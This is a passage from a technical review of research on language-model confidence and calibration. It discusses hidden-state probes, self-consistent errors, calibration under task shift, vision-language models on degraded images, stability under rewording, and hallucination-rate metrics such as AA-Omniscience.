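| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.927 |
| TriviaQA probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.847 | 0.948 |

Measuring variation across samples was bound to work poorly in the first column, because all the samples agree. The probes also lost accuracy but stayed well above chance. Tan and colleagues trained them on sets in which every wrong answer was a self-consistent error, which gave them an advantage over Xi and colleagues' probe. A probe trained on an ordinary mixture of answers gets fewer such examples and may learn to treat consistency as a sign of correctness. An AUROC of 0.79 also doesn't show that the probe's scores were low enough to serve as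 probabilities.

The second model helped because different models tend to make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen's errors were self-consistent. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states judged that model's answers to SciQ questions with an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B's hidden states reached 0.874 on the same answers, and combining the two raised this only to 0.879. Most of the useful information therefore came from a larger model that could probably answer more of the questions correctly. Using a second model in this way catches errors but does not elicit the first model's own uncertainty.

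Larger models may not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found partial detection in a different setting. Three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answered numerical questions about company filings, such as how much a figure had changed from one year to the next. Wang called an answer confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. On FinQA, the larger of two datasets, 19% of all answers from Qwen3-8B were confident and wrong.

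On confident answers to FinQA questions, probes had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77, while the best of P(True) and token probabilities reached 0.55 to 0.62. Wang also trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which had an AUROC of 0.625. That probe can only have used surface features of the text, so the real probes' gain is smaller than a comparison with chance (0.5) suggests. On the second dataset, TAT-QA, the probes' advantage was statistically clear for only one of the three models.

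The FinQA result is still useful in practice. If reviewers could check 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers, they would find 40% of the confident errors by ranking answers with the probe, compared with 23% using P(True). Even with the probe, they would miss 60% of the confident errors.

The most common of these errors were computation errors, in which the model found the right figures in the filing but calculated the wrong result, so many of the errors were not false beliefs. The probe's advantage was largest for computation errors and for answers with the wrong sign. When a model applies the wrong operation, its activations may contain conflicting information that is absent when it has learned a false fact. This would explain why probes do better here than on Cheang and colleagues' associated errors, although nobody has compared the two kinds of error with the same probe.

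A model can also repeat an error when it has the right information. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models can give wrong answers with high certainty even when they have the right information, and that existing remedies do little to prevent this. In *HACK* (2025), when models had the right information, between 9% and 43% of their errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

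Repeating a wrong answer isn't enough to show that a model believes it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when someone rewords the question from errors that recur under every wording. In the first case, the model can produce the right answer without new information. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) studies errors caused by misleading passages. If a model repeats a wrong answer after reading a retrieved text, the researchers ask the question again without the text. They attribute the error to the text only if the model then strongly favors the right answer.

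Xi and colleagues changed only the order of the options, so some of the stable errors they found might disappear if the questions were reworded. Rewording is an easy check that works on closed models, but it can't detect an error that recurs under every wording. Hidden states are also least likely to help with those errors.

### When accuracy falls or the task changes

A source of confidence can also fail because the new questions are much harder than the ones used to fit it. Qwen3-14B gets about 73% of TriviaQA questions right but only 7% of SimpleQA questions, and the probe's ECE rises from 0.015 on TriviaQA to 0.075 on SimpleQA. ECE also rises for the models that Xi and colleagues trained on TriviaQA, from 0.012 to 0.111 for Probe-SD-Q, the model trained on average probe scores, and from 0.048 to 0.109 for ConfTuner.

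Like the probe, both trained models did worse on SimpleQA than if they had given every answer the same confidence, equal to their overall accuracy. That would have improved Probe-SD-Q's Brier score from 0.101 to 0.071 and ConfTuner's from 0.068 to 0.050. Reinforcement learning has not removed the problem either. Damani and colleagues' RLCR model, trained on HotpotQA, had an ECE of 0.06 on TriviaQA and 0.34 on SimpleQA.

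Part of the difficulty is that a probability depends on how common right answers are. Suppose that right and wrong answers produced the same hidden states on both datasets, and that only their proportions changed. A probe's score p could then be corrected from the old accuracy a to the new accuracy a′ with this formula:

ln[p′ / (1 − p′)] = ln[p / (1 − p)] + ln[a′ / (1 − a′)] − ln[a / (1 − a)]

With an old accuracy of 0.73 and a new one of 0.07, the probe's score of 0.665 for the York answer would become 0.05. The evidence for that answer would be the same, but the prior odds of it being correct would be much lower.

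Real hidden states change with the questions, which sometimes makes the correction unnecessary. The probe stayed calibrated on EntityQuestions without adjustment, so the model's activations must have reflected how unfamiliar those questions were. They did so less completely on SimpleQA. A developer can't tell whether a new task needs the correction without graded answers from that task.

Mathematics shows the opposite shift. On MATH-500, the TriviaQA probe still ranked Qwen3-14B's answers well, but its scores averaged only about 0.55 when 94% of the answers were right. If w · h + b is lower by the same amount for every math answer, the ranking stays the same but all the probabilities are too low. Fitting a new scale would correct most of such an error, but this again requires graded math problems.

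A probe can become worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones when the task changes. When Wang trained a probe on one of two sets of numerical questions about company filings and tested it on the other, AUROC fell by about 0.07 to 0.16. The transferred probe was usually worse than P(True) or the token probabilities, which need no training. Even tasks that look similar to a developer can therefore require separate probes.

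### Degraded images

A dark or blurred photograph can lack the information a model needs. Two 2026 studies of small open models tested whether confidence falls on such images. Both measured internal confidence by token probability, not with a probe, and neither tried calibration training.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked two models to identify the food in 100 photographs, each with four options, and then damaged the photographs in six ways, such as compression, motion blur and low light, at three levels of severity. One model, Qwen2-VL-2B, stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. At the harshest level of every kind of damage except low light, the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.88 for its stated confidence and 0.91 to 0.98 for its token probability.

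These figures support the paper's title less firmly than they seem. The model was so accurate that each figure is based on between 1 and 13 wrong answers. The second model, SmolVLM, rarely stated a readable confidence, and its token probability detected errors less reliably.

In severe low light, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about what guessing would give, but its average stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its average token probability by 0.06. Temperature scaling, fitted on undamaged photographs, raised expected calibration error in this condition from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before passing an image to the model, because no confidence threshold would have caught this failure.

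In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) added simulated fog to street and outdoor scenes. They drew a red box around one object and asked five models to choose what it was from four options. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-2B at different visibilities:

| Visibility | Accuracy | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5 m | 97% | 0.98 |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 0.89 |
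| 1.95 m | 25% | 0.53 |

At 1.95 m, this model's average token-based confidence was still 0.81 and its stated confidence 0.90. Three other models showed the same pattern. In the fifth, SmolVLM2, token-based confidence fell along with accuracy, but the model was underconfident even in clear conditions.

The two studies mostly agree that token probability can rank answers while the object is partly visible, but not once the image no longer contains the answer. At that point the model can only guess, so an AUROC near 0.5 is unavoidable. The failure is that the model's confidence did not fall to about 0.25, as it should have.

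Fauzan and Surya also gave the models a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". At 7.8 m visibility, the four confident models chose it on 85% to 97% of the questions, so they could respond to the poor image even though their confidence did not. The wording mattered, since Qwen3-VL-2B chose a plain "I don't know" on only 53% of the same questions. Asking for a low number when the image was unclear did not help. With that request, Qwen3-VL-2B's confidence averaged 0.96 in the thickest fog.

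The extra option did not work in every case. When the four models were instead asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the boxed object was a bus, they abstained on at most 10% of questions at 7.8 m and mostly answered "No". SmolVLM2 abstained too often, choosing the first abstention option on 96% of the undamaged images.

### Rewording

A model's confidence in a fact should stay the same however the fact is worded. In 2024, Mahaut and colleagues tested this by generating about eight paraphrases of each Wikipedia statement and PopQA question, without retraining the probes or changing the prompts.

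Rewording the statements hardly changed each method's average performance. But the probe's scores for individual statements could vary widely, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 across wordings for some facts. An average over thousands of statements can hide this variation because rewording raises some scores and lowers others. A user who asks a question in only one way could not tell that the score depends on the wording.

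Probes trained only on English statements also worked on French and Polish translations. The areas under the precision-recall curve were 0.73 to 0.91 for French and 0.61 to 0.91 for Polish, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. For models with at least 40 billion parameters, the scores for the same facts in different languages had rank correlations above 0.7. The models therefore seem to represent confidence in related ways across languages, but a translated fact can still get a different score.

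In 2026, Xia and colleagues reported much steadier scores. They kept each question fixed and gave the model ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". On SciQ, the standard deviation across the versions averaged 0.01 for stated confidence, 0.05 for P(True) and 0.11 for a probe on the last layer. Mahaut and colleagues changed the wording of the fact itself, so these results neither contradict theirs nor show that the older problem has gone away.

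Confidence scores can also easily be stable without being informative. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues built a score that reflected only the difficulty of each question and ignored the answers. It was perfectly stable and almost perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.83.

Xi and colleagues found the same trade-off when they reordered the options on MMLU. With ordinary sampling noise removed, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had a standard deviation of 0.018 across the four orders, compared with 0.051 for the probe. The stated confidence moved less because it was near 0.9 for almost every answer. The model trained on probe scores had a standard deviation of 0.036, so training can make confidence steadier than the probe's while keeping most of the probe's ability to rank answers.

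### Reliance on graded answers

Most of the successful probes and training methods need answers graded as right or wrong. Grading works well for short trivia answers. When people checked 500 of Xi and colleagues' automatically graded answers, they corrected only two labels, and the probe's ECE did not change. But the check can't rule out grading errors that coincide with the probe's own errors, for example on ambiguous questions or little-known people.

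Grading other tasks takes more judgment. Wang's grading program had to accept answers in different units, because a filing may give figures in thousands while the answer key uses millions. Wang estimated that 4% to 6% of the labels were still wrong. Essays and advice are even harder to grade because they can be partly right. Training on agreement between samples avoids grading, but it sets a high confidence target for errors the model repeats.

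Most of the detailed evidence comes from open models with fewer than about 15 billion parameters and from questions with short, checkable answers. A few experiments include models with 70 billion or more, and the largest that Xia and colleagues tested had 123 billion. Larger models are right more often, but Tan and colleagues' counts suggest that their remaining errors are harder to detect.

### What guessing rates show about leading models

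Outside researchers usually can't read the hidden states of the leading closed models. They can measure how often a model answers when it doesn't know. In its AA-Omniscience test, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis (2025) calls this the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

Rates can be high even for leading models and can change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate at maximum effort was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement did not reduce accuracy, although similar improvements have in some other models.

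These rates do not measure calibration, because the formula does not use the model's confidence. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions, states 60% confidence each time and gets 60 right. Its ECE is 0, but its hallucination rate is 40/40, or 100%. Another model abstains on 90 questions, answers the other ten with 99% confidence and gets five right. Its hallucination rate is 5/95, or about 5%, but its ECE on the answers it gave is 0.49.

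The rate is also a poor measure of what a model knows. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page at one point listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, with the lowest rate, 1%. A model can get a very low rate by refusing nearly every question, since the formula doesn't penalize abstaining on questions the model would have answered correctly.

The firm's main score, the Omniscience Index, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. Answering therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A perfectly calibrated model that answered only in those cases would still give many wrong answers, and its hallucination rate would depend on how many questions fell just above that threshold.

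A low guessing rate is useful to someone who would rather get no answer than a wrong one, but it does not show how far to trust the answers the model does give. Measuring that requires a confidence level for each answer, as in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' tests of earlier closed models.
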